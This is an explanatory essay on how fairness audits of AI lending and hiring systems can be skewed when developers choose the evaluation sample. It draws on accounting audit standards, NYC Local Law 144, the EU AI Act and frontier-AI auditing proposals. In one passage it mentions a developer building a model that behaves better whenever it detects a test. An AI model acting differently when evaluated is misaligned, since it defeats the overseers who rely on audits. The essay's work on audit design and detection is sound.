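# Can a developer pass a fairness audit by choosing its own evaluation sample? What audit sampling in accounting shows

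## What an audit sample is and who can choose it

A fairness audit examines whether a system that makes decisions about people favours one group over another. The auditor usually draws a conclusion about all the decisions from a sample of them, much as financial auditors do with company accounts. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how the sample was chosen. With AI systems, the developer often chooses it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical audit as one where the auditee, the party under audit, hands over a subset of its own data.

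### A lender with a ratio of 0.70

For example, a lender's model might decide 2,000 loan applications, 1,000 from each of two groups, and approve 600 from group A and 420 from group B.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Here it is 60% minus 42%, or 18 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which here is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The two measures can rank cases differently. For example, approval rates of 98% and 80% are also 18 points apart, but their ratio is 0.82.

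A common threshold for the ratio is 0.8, and this lender falls below it. With 600 approvals in group A, it would have needed 480 in group B, 60 more than it gave.

The threshold comes from US hiring rules. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text codified by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This was always a rule of thumb, and a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme has made the pool of applicants atypical.

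The rule's legal basis is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, while noting that they remained in effect. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date.

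Lending falls under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the rules there have already changed. In April 2026 the federal consumer finance regulator finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact under that act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026), and two organisations sued over it on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). So a ratio of 0.70 does not by itself show that a US lender has broken the law. Researchers, including Lafargue and colleagues, still use 0.8 as a yardstick, and court rulings do not affect how the ratio is calculated.

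### Why auditors sample, and two ways to be wrong

Auditors of US public companies follow *AS 2315*, a sampling standard issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account balance or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole, called the population. For the lender, the population is all 2,000 decisions.

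The board allows this because examining everything takes time and money, which the auditor weighs against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the savings don't justify accepting any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine all the data. Even when auditors sample an account, they examine every item too important to leave to chance, such as an invoice large enough to matter on its own.

This argument applies only partly to AI. A computer can count the approvals in a log of 2,000 rows instantly, so anyone who has the lender's log doesn't need to sample it to calculate the ratio. Sampling saves labour when a person has to read each file, for example to judge whether a refusal was justified. When no such reading is needed, a fairness auditor sees only some of the decisions because the auditee shares only some of them, which Lafargue and colleagues attribute to "regulatory or sovereignty reasons".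 A developer's sample deserves more suspicion than an accountant's because it often reflects limited access rather than an effort to save labour.

Even a properly drawn sample can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the auditor draws 100 applicants at random from each of the lender's groups. On average the sample will contain 60 approvals from group A and 42 from group B, but both numbers vary by chance. In about 16% of such samples the ratio is 0.8 or higher and the lender passes. With 400 applicants from each group, that happens less than 1% of the time. Sampling risk is the risk that a properly drawn sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the whole population would give. It shrinks as the sample grows, and the auditor can calculate it in advance.

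A fair lender can also fail the audit by mistake. The PCAOB treats this error mainly as a loss of efficiency, because an auditor who gets a bad result will ordinarily do more work and discover the false alarm. A false pass isn't corrected this way, because the auditor stops looking.

Nonsampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling, so checking every item does not reduce it. The auditor may choose a procedure that cannot answer the question, or fail to recognise a false document. The board gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts in a company's books. Even accurate replies will not reveal a debt that the company left out of the books.

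According to the board, good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level (an amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026). This is plausible for the auditor's own mistakes, but much less so when the developer picks the evidence, because supervision inside the audit firm does not change what the developer sends. The 16% above holds only because the 200 applicants were chosen at random. If the lender chose them, no such percentage could be calculated.

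### Four arrangements

What matters, then, is who picks the 200 records and who can look at the other 1,800.

In an auditor's draw, the auditor picks by chance from the full list of decisions. The PCAOB asks auditors to give every item in the population an opportunity to be selected, which allows them to project from the sample to the rest. In one of its illustrations, an auditor takes every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatements, and projects $60,000 for the whole population. Multiplying by twenty makes sense only if the 950 unopened items are much like the 50 opened ones. The lender's staff have no say in which records the auditor opens, though they might still have left decisions off the list or entered false ones.

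A sample that the lender can predict looks the same on paper as one it can't, because the auditor still picks from the full list. The lender can predict the sample if, for example, the auditor takes every twentieth record and starts from the same place each year. It can then fix any problems in those files and leave the rest as they are, so the files the auditor opens no longer resemble the unopened ones.

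In a checkable submission, the lender picks the 200 records and someone other than the auditor can compare them with all 2,000. Lafargue and colleagues study this case. Their auditor computes the ratio from the submitted records and sees nothing else. A supervisory authority above the auditor, such as the French banking regulator ACPR or a court-appointed expert, has access to the full data. The auditee is liable separately for an unfair model and for submitting a subset from which the auditor could not judge the model.

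This arrangement is somewhat odd because an authority that holds all 2,000 decisions can calculate the 0.70 itself, and then needs the sample only to establish whether the lender misled the auditor. The sample matters most when the authority does not examine the full set, so most of the protection comes from the lender's belief that the authority might examine it.

In the last arrangement, unchecked publication, the lender puts either the 200 records or only the ratio it computed from them in a public report, and nobody outside the company can see the remaining records. Readers who are given the 200 records can recompute the ratio, but they can't find out how the lender chose them.

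None of this depends on who employs the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and from third parties such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. An external auditor may have full access to the lender's database if the contract allows it, while a journalist with no ties to the lender may have only the published file. An auditor's independence is valuable, but readers can't tell from it which arrangement produced the number.

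### Choosing records and falsifying answers

Suppose the lender submits 100 records from each group, with 60 approvals in each, so the ratio of approval rates is 1.0. Every record can be true, and an auditor who traces all 200 back to a signed loan agreement or a refusal letter will find nothing wrong. The fault is in which records the lender selected. A sample chosen by the auditee is called a curated sample.

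Falsifying the answers is different from choosing the sample. The lender might mark a refused applicant as approved, or a developer might build a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test. Lafargue and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose engineers designed cars to recognise an emissions test and temporarily reduce their emissions. Inspectors would have been fooled even if they had picked the cars at random.

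Tracing records to their source can expose a false answer, but it never detects a curated sample. Drawing the sample at random prevents curation but doesn't expose false answers, so an auditor who does only one of these leaves the other problem unaddressed. A larger sample solves neither problem, because both are part of nonsampling risk.

Curation needs no bad intent. Say the lender's export tool leaves out applications with incomplete income documents, and nobody gives it a thought. Here is how the 2,000 decisions might divide:

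| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete files | 455 of 700 (65%) | 290 of 500 (58%) | 0.89 |
| Incomplete files | 145 of 300 (48%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | 0.54 |
| All files | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.70 |

An auditor who receives the complete files finds that the lender passes comfortably. Sampling at random from those 1,200 files does not help, and a larger sample only makes the auditor more confident in the 0.89 figure, which the lender in this example also believes.

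Selection of this kind can happen long before an audit. Under the hiring guidelines, an employer with many applicants may keep its records of impact "on a sample basis", provided the sample suits the applicant population and is large enough. This is a sensible way to reduce record-keeping, but it also means that the employer decides, perhaps years ahead, which records a later auditor can sample from.

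Leaving out the incomplete files has the same effect on the ratio whether the lender hid them or forgot them, but the reason affects what happens next. The PCAOB expects an auditor who discovers fraud to consider its implications more broadly than those of an error, since a company that deceives in one place may have done so elsewhere. The records alone will seldom show whether the lender left the files out deliberately. Comparing the complete files with the full set can show that they don't represent it well, but someone then has to ask the lender why the others were left out.

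### How far the comparison with accounting goes

Financial and fairness audits are most alike in that a party with a stake in the result holds the records. In a financial audit, that party is the company that wants a clean opinion. Under the rules in both fields, the record holder does not get the benefit of the doubt when records are missing. If a document supporting a sampled item is missing, the PCAOB tells the auditor to consider whether the conclusion would change if the item were wrong. If it would, the auditor has to look for other evidence. Either way, the auditor should consider what the missing document implies about management's honesty. Under the harsher rule in the EEOC text, agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required data if the employer also has too few workers from some group.

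The comparison with accounting is weaker when the auditor wants to check a record against other evidence. A sale leaves a ledger entry, an invoice, a shipping document and a payment, and people outside the company hold some of these. An auditor who suspects that a company has left sales out of its books can check the shipping documents against the ledger. The lender's decisions also left some outside evidence, since applicants received letters and money. Many AI records have no such evidence. The only record of how a model answered a set of test questions may be the developer's own log, with no customer who could contradict it. There is often no natural population to sample from either, because the developer may have written the test questions itself, whereas a company's sales for the year are a definite set.

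Financial audits also have legal backing. Cen and Alur point to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, under which US financial audits serve to detect fraud and confirm that reports are accurate and complete, and to the PCAOB and its British counterpart, which oversee the auditors. They wrote in 2024 that few laws had historically required AI audits, though this was beginning to change.

A financial auditor can't rerun last year's sales, but an AI auditor with query access can submit applications of its own choosing to the lender's model and record the results. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least this much access, because the answers definitely come from the system itself, while evidence obtained in other ways is less conclusive. However, these queries test only the current model. If the lender has retrained it since deciding the 2,000 applications, the results are weak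 evidence of how those applicants were treated.

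## What current audit rules let the developer choose

Laws that require audits of AI systems regulate the auditor's independence in more detail than the choice of records. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools, the EU AI Act covers a wide class of high-risk systems, and the EU Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms. A group of researchers has also proposed audits for "frontier" AI companies, which build the most capable models. The developer's freedom to choose differs a good deal among the four:

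| | Who supplies the data | Who selects the sample | Who hires the auditor | Who may see the full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Usually whoever supplies the data | Employer or vendor | The city, if it investigates |
| EU AI Act (hiring and credit tools) | Developer | Developer | Nobody, as the developer assesses itself | National authorities, for test data and logs |
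| Digital Services Act | Platform | Auditor, if it uses its right of access | Platform | Auditor and European Commission |
| Frontier AI proposal | AI company | Auditor sets the tests | AI company, for now | Auditor, more fully at higher levels |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening job candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The auditor calculates each group's disparate impact ratio, which the city calls an "impact ratio". Neither the law nor the city's rule for applying it sets a minimum ratio. One example in the rule includes a ratio of 0.33, with no consequence for the employer.

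The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor can still choose the auditor and pay its fee, and the vendor still holds the data. In the rule's first example, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data it has collected from several employers.

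The audit normally has to use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool. But the rule does not specify the period, the share of the records or who selects them. A vendor could supply all its records, only last spring's, or only the complete files, and any of these would appear to satisfy the rule. For tools that give scores, the selection also changes the cutoff, because the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the sample's median.

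An employer may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule does not define that phrase, and statisticians normally use it to describe a difference between groups, not an audit. So the parties have some room to decide how much data is enough. The published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and where the test data came from.

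When calculating impact ratios, the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's first example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. They are the only combination of sex and race in the example with a ratio below 0.8, and the auditor could leave them out because they make up 0.7% of the data. The exclusion is defensible because one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor must also justify the exclusion and publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can work out the missing ratio.

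People whose sex or race nobody recorded are a bigger problem. The calculation excludes them, and the employer publishes only their number. The same example has 250 of them, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8. Real records can have far larger gaps. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that went through the hiring-software company pymetrics, and race was missing for about 60% of the applicants.

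Their study also shows that pooling positions can hide adverse impact. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also calculated the ratio for each position, and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. About one position in ten showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced.

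The New York rule lets a vendor pool data from many employers and does not require separate figures for each position. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data before it relies on a pooled audit, but its results may then be hidden in the average, even if nobody removes a record. The pymetrics records show what a pooled audit could miss, but they end in December 2022, just before the law took effect, so they are not evidence of what any New York audit missed.

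Because the rules leave so much to the vendor, it matters that someone checks the published summaries. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that some concerned the auditor's independence and others the data or method. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

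All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison can't show how many others failed to publish a required one. Companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including reviews of system documentation, but declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had flagged.

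Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a city department with a new commissioner, more staff and a stronger interest in algorithmic decision-making. The commissioner has subpoena power, so the city could presumably obtain the records behind a vendor's sample. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

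### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendments

In the EU, no hiring or credit tool has yet had to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone those requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the postponed uses.

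Once the requirements apply, a high-risk system will need a conformity assessment. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as "the process of demonstrating whether the requirements" for such systems "have been fulfilled". Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, developers of hiring and credit tools do this assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws.

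The developer also chooses the test data. The Act defines testing data as "data used for providing an independent evaluation of the AI system", but "independent" appears to mean separate from the training data, and the definition does not require an independent person to be involved. Article 10, again in its 2024 wording, requires the data to be "sufficiently representative", and under self-assessment the developer judges whether its own selection meets that standard.

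National authorities have the power to check a developer's self-assessment, but the Act does not require them to do so for every system. Article 74 of the 2024 text gives them full access to the training, validation and testing data. Under Article 21, they can also request the logs that a system generates automatically, if the developer controls them. Logs would be more useful than test data for detecting a curated sample, because they cover decisions that the developer did not select for the assessment.

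Logs may also lack the information needed to compare groups. A lender that never recorded its applicants' ethnicity cannot calculate a ratio by ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the collection of such data. The amendments relax this somewhat. Under the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers of systems outside the high-risk class, and organisations that use AI systems, may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the same paragraph does not require them to look for it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory arm for AI, among the main changes.

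### Audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act gives auditors much better access. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The platform hires the auditor, but it must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions, and it may not hamper or unduly influence the audit. No auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Cen and Alur.

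An auditor with a right to all relevant data can draw its own sample, and a platform that insisted on choosing the records would probably be in breach. But Article 37 does not specify a sampling method and leaves audit methods to separate Commission rules. The auditor also cannot ask for records it does not know exist. These audits test whether a platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates, so a platform could pass without anyone calculating a fairness ratio.

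Besides the audit, the Commission can order a platform to open its databases and algorithms, and approved researchers can apply for data. A platform that gave its auditor a flattering selection would therefore risk someone else finding the rest. The lender that submitted 200 records might never face that risk.

### A proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

Developers of the most capable models usually let outside assessors see non-public information only under individual contracts, and the terms rarely become public. Under these contracts, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose a system of private auditors who would verify the companies' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs)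 describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
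- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less on trust, but are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company.

On this scale, even the best audits available in January 2026 could not rule out that a company had deceived its auditor, for example with a misleading selection of evidence. So a reader who sees "AAL-1" on a report should ask where the evidence came from.

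Brundage and colleagues propose access that, besides test results, can include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and level. They also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria rather than only validate those the company chose. For safety audits, who chooses the metrics matters as much as who chooses the records, because a developer that picks the test limits what the results can show.

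The proposal is less settled on how auditors should be paid. Usually the company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would use standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would also require a cooling-off period for staff who move between the industry and audit firms. A body modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the executive summary, they recommend that alternatives to payment by the company "should also be urgently explored", and they discuss these alternatives and the risks of the usual arrangement in an appendix.

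### What happened in Gujarat when plants stopped choosing their auditors

One alternative has had a large field test, though in pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the test. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay an environmental auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

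The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians revisited some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

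Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating reading as compliant. The plants they audited also reduced emissions, perhaps because accurate reporting made penalties more likely.

The experiment is unusually good evidence that an auditor's incentives affect what the auditor reports. Auditors in the same state, applying the same pollution limits, reported very different results once the plants no longer controlled their hiring and payment. But the experiment changed several things at once, so its main comparison cannot separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat measurements. A fixed fee alone might have achieved little, since an auditor could have taken it and still made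 up the readings. If an AI regulator copied only the central fund, it would be relying on a measure that nobody had tested separately.

It also leaves open who chooses the sample. In Gujarat, the auditors who filed false reports could have measured the emissions themselves, so they did not depend on readings selected by the plants. If the lender in the earlier example submits only its complete files, a randomly assigned and centrally paid auditor will still honestly calculate a ratio of 0.89, and a repeat check on the same files will give the same result. To catch the selection, the second auditor has to go back to all 2,000 decisions, as the technicians in Gujarat went back to the chimney.

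Under Local Law 144, the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and the rule doesn't provide for a routine second check of the data. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform still pays the auditor, but the auditor gets access to the records. Access to records would do more to prevent a developer from using a curated sample, while central payment would do more to keep an auditor from ignoring problems.

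### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Developers have real reasons to limit what auditors see. Cen and Alur discuss protecting trade secrets, the security and privacy risks of opening up data, and auditors' limited budgets and expertise. Even EU regulators may handle personal data only as far as necessary and proportionate. A loan file can contain a person's income and debts, and the applicant may not expect an auditor to read it.

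These are reasons to limit how many records an auditor sees and under what conditions, but they have little to do with who picks the records. A random draw of 200 applications exposes about as much personal information as 200 applications the lender picks. To make the draw, the auditor needs only a numbered list without names or details, and the lender can then black out the names in the chosen files. The 200 approvals and refusals also reveal little about how the model works.

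When the developer cannot release the data, the auditor can examine it on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. At the lender, an auditor could calculate the exact ratio from the full log, without sampling, and take away only the number of applications and approvals in each group, with no personal data. The auditor would still have to establish that the log was complete.

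The paper also suggests AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. This is riskier here because, if the company runs the summariser or decides what goes into it, the auditor would again be reading what the company selected.

The pymetrics study is an example of a company protecting confidential information without controlling the result. Bommasani and colleagues signed nondisclosure agreements covering proprietary information and had access to the data for a limited time, but under the contract pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research. Their study covered 1,746 positions and reported an unfavourable finding from the company's own records. In an earlier study, which pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and found that the company did constrain them during training to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics agreed to share its data, but a vendor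 that expected bad news could have refused, which is why a legal right of access matters.

The burden on developers is a better argument against frequent, deep audits than against random selection. On-site visits take up staff time, and small developers will feel this most. Letting the auditor pick the row numbers adds almost no work. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They would let companies publish a redacted report while boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one. Even in a redacted report, the auditor can state who selected the records and from what list, since neither fact reveals a trade secret.

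## Fixing the population and checking that nothing is missing

Even when the auditor picks the row numbers, the lender usually compiles the list of rows. Suppose the list omits 125 of the applicants the lender refused in group B. Group B's approval rate then rises from 42% (420 out of 1,000) to 48% (420 out of 875), while group A's stays at 60% (600 out of 1,000). The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80, just enough to reach the common threshold.

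As with the complete files in the earlier example, the auditor can't correct the ratio by sampling the remaining 1,875 rows at random, or even by reading all of them. A random sample supports conclusions about the unopened records because chance alone decided which ones went unopened. Something other than chance kept the 125 missing records off the list, so the sample would look the same whether they were all refusals, all approvals or a mixture.

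The PCAOB tells auditors who are looking for items omitted from a company's accounts to select from a source that includes those items. Auditors call this testing for completeness. A list is complete if it includes every record that belongs to the population.

### Deciding what belongs on the list

Nobody can call a list incomplete without first saying what should be on it. The manual for US federal financial audits, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO (2026)), has auditors describe the population and its source, define the period, establish what evidence is available, and test whether the population is complete and valid. For the lender's model, the auditor has to settle at least four points:

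- **Period.** If the audit covers January to June, an application that arrived in June and was refused in July could fall on either side.
- **Model version.** If the lender retrained the model in April, the half-year mixes two models, and the average may describe neither.
- **Decision.** The model's recommendation can differ from the final decision if loan officers can overrule it. Some people may also have withdrawn, or the website may have turned them away before the model scored them.
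- **Groups.** The auditor needs to know who recorded each applicant's group, and what to do with applicants whose group nobody recorded.

Most of these questions have more than one defensible answer, so the auditor should write the answers down before anyone calculates a ratio. Otherwise, a lender that knew the results could argue for whichever definition suited it. A written definition also makes it easier to tell a legitimate exclusion from an omission. If the definition includes incomplete applications, the lender can't later explain their absence by saying that it never counts them.

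### Comparing the list with other totals

The quickest way to check a list is to compare its total with one from another source. In a financial audit, the auditor might check that a list of everything customers owe adds up to the balance in the general ledger, the company's main book of accounts. If the totals differ, the auditor also tests the items that explain the difference. According to GAO, without this reconciliation the auditor can draw a conclusion only about the list it tested, not the recorded balance. Similarly, picking files from a drawer is a valid way to sample only if the auditor has established that the drawer holds all of them.

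The auditor may also examine how the company extracted the list, including the settings it used. In the earlier lender example, this could reveal that the export tool skipped applications with incomplete income documents. The PCAOB's general standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them.

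AI decisions have no ledger balance, but they can often be counted in several places. The lender's servers may log every request to the model. If another company hosts the model and charges per request, its bills also record the number of requests. The application system may also number applications in sequence, so a missing application leaves a gap.

These counts will rarely agree at first, because servers repeat failed requests and staff run tests. The auditor should ask the lender to use numbers to explain the whole difference. In an example from GAO, a company's interest costs are $15 million higher than the auditor expected. If management says only that the company borrowed more and that rates rose, that explains why costs were higher but not why they were $15 million higher. Similarly, saying that some requests were tests doesn't account for 125 missing applications unless the lender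 can show that there were 125 tests.

The auditor can still put limits on the ratio when a gap is unexplained. If the application system issued 2,000 numbers and the list has 1,875 rows, the auditor can calculate the ratio for every possible mix of groups and outcomes among the missing 125. The lowest value is 0.70, if all 125 were refused applicants from group B, and the highest is about 0.91. An honest auditor would report that range instead of 0.80.

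If the decision list and the server log both come from one database, a record missing from the database will be missing from both, and their counts will still match. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than purely internal evidence, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. When a company passes on electronic information from outside, the auditor has to test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. It would be simpler for the auditor to get the hosting bills directly from the hosting company.

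A comparison of this kind once revealed that Facebook had given researchers an incomplete population. Through a research consortium called Social Science One, the company supplied data on how people used links on its platform, but accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. According to The Independent, researchers worked with the data for two years without knowing this, until Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared it with figures Facebook had published separately.

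Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) then repeated their analysis with the corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. Leaving out half the population had made Facebook look worse than it was, so such an omission doesn't always benefit the company.

The same dataset also left out links that users had shared publicly fewer than 100 times, and the researchers knew this. Allen and colleagues could therefore apply the same cutoff to an independent panel of internet users and measure its effect. Fake news made up 2.5% of the panel's clicks on Facebook without the cutoff and 7% with it. An auditor can often correct for an exclusion that the developer discloses, even a large one.

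### Tracing in both directions

Totals can agree even when the records are wrong. For example, a duplicate row can offset a missing one, which is one reason auditors look for duplicates. To find particular errors, the auditor has to trace individual records, and the direction of tracing affects which errors the auditor can find.

To test for false entries, the auditor picks expenses recorded in the ledger and looks for the invoice behind each one. Starting from the invoices would miss expenses that the company invented, because they have no invoice. To test for missing entries, the auditor starts outside the ledger, for example by checking shipping documents against recorded sales. Auditors check stock in both directions, tracing items from the count sheets to the shelves and from the shelves to the count sheets, as described in an older international standard in Chartered Accountants Ireland's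 *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*.

In accounting, auditors can sometimes save work by testing an account only for false entries or only for missing ones. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, so an error in one normally shows up in another. GAO allows auditors to test assets for false entries and debts for missing ones, and to rely on tests of related accounts to catch the other errors. If the auditor isn't testing the related accounts, it should test for both kinds of error. A log of AI decisions usually has no second account, so a fairness auditor should test it for both false and missing entries.

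Four kinds of error would make the lender's ratio look better than it is:

| Error | Where the auditor starts | Where the auditor looks |
|---|---|---|
| False approval in group B | Lender's list | Loan agreement and payment |
| Missing refusal in group B | Outside list of applicants | Lender's list |
| False refusal in group A | Lender's list | Refusal letter, or the applicant |
| Missing approval in group A | Bank's record of loans paid out | Lender's list |

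Missing refusals are the hardest to find, because an approved loan leaves payment records, while a refusal may leave only a letter that the applicant has thrown away. Missing refusals in group B are also the error in the opening example.

Professional auditors often get this wrong. When PCAOB inspectors find a deficiency, they send the audit firm a "comment form". *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) says that in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, about 17% of these forms described too little testing of the accuracy and completeness of company data or similar reports. Some of these auditors had not properly tested the lists from which they chose their samples. The figure is a share of forms, not audits, so it doesn't give the overall failure rate.

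The UK's Financial Reporting Council found a similar weakness when it reviewed seven large audit firms. Its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* reports that some teams did not understand that testing a company's report is a way to find out whether the report is reliable. One method it describes is to check items from the report against the company's system. This would catch an invented item but not a missing one. For missing items, the review gives the example of checking that suppliers' invoices appear in the company's report of what it owes.

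The Pentagon has struggled with completeness on a much larger scale. Its inspector general's report, *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (DoW OIG, 2026), lists 26 material weaknesses in its finances. One concerns the "universe of transactions", the complete set from which auditors could select items for testing. The department has also failed to enter some assets in its property records, including some from the Joint Strike Fighter programme, so auditors could not find them by sampling those records. For 2026, the auditors planned to travel to all significant installations and count the stock themselves.

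The inspector general issued a disclaimer, meaning the auditors could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. It was the eighth in a row, and the department failed again in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). The department had 26 weaknesses, so the incomplete list can't be the only reason for the disclaimer. Still, a fairness auditor who cannot establish that a list is complete could likewise decline to give a verdict on the population.

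### How many missing applicants the auditor would find

In the lending example, the 125 missing people are 12.5% of group B's 1,000 applicants. The auditor obtains a list of group B applicants from an independent source, perhaps a credit bureau that the lender consulted or a broker who referred customers. It picks 25 names at random and looks for each one on the lender's list. Each person has an 87.5% chance of being there, so the chance of finding at least one omission is:

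1 − 0.875^25 ≈ 0.96

The auditor will therefore discover the problem about 96% of the time. Twenty-five names are enough because the auditor only needs to find one missing person to justify a wider search, not to estimate an approval rate. If the outside list doesn't give people's groups, the auditor has to pick from all 2,000 applicants. Only 6.25% of them are missing, so the chance of finding one falls to about 80%.

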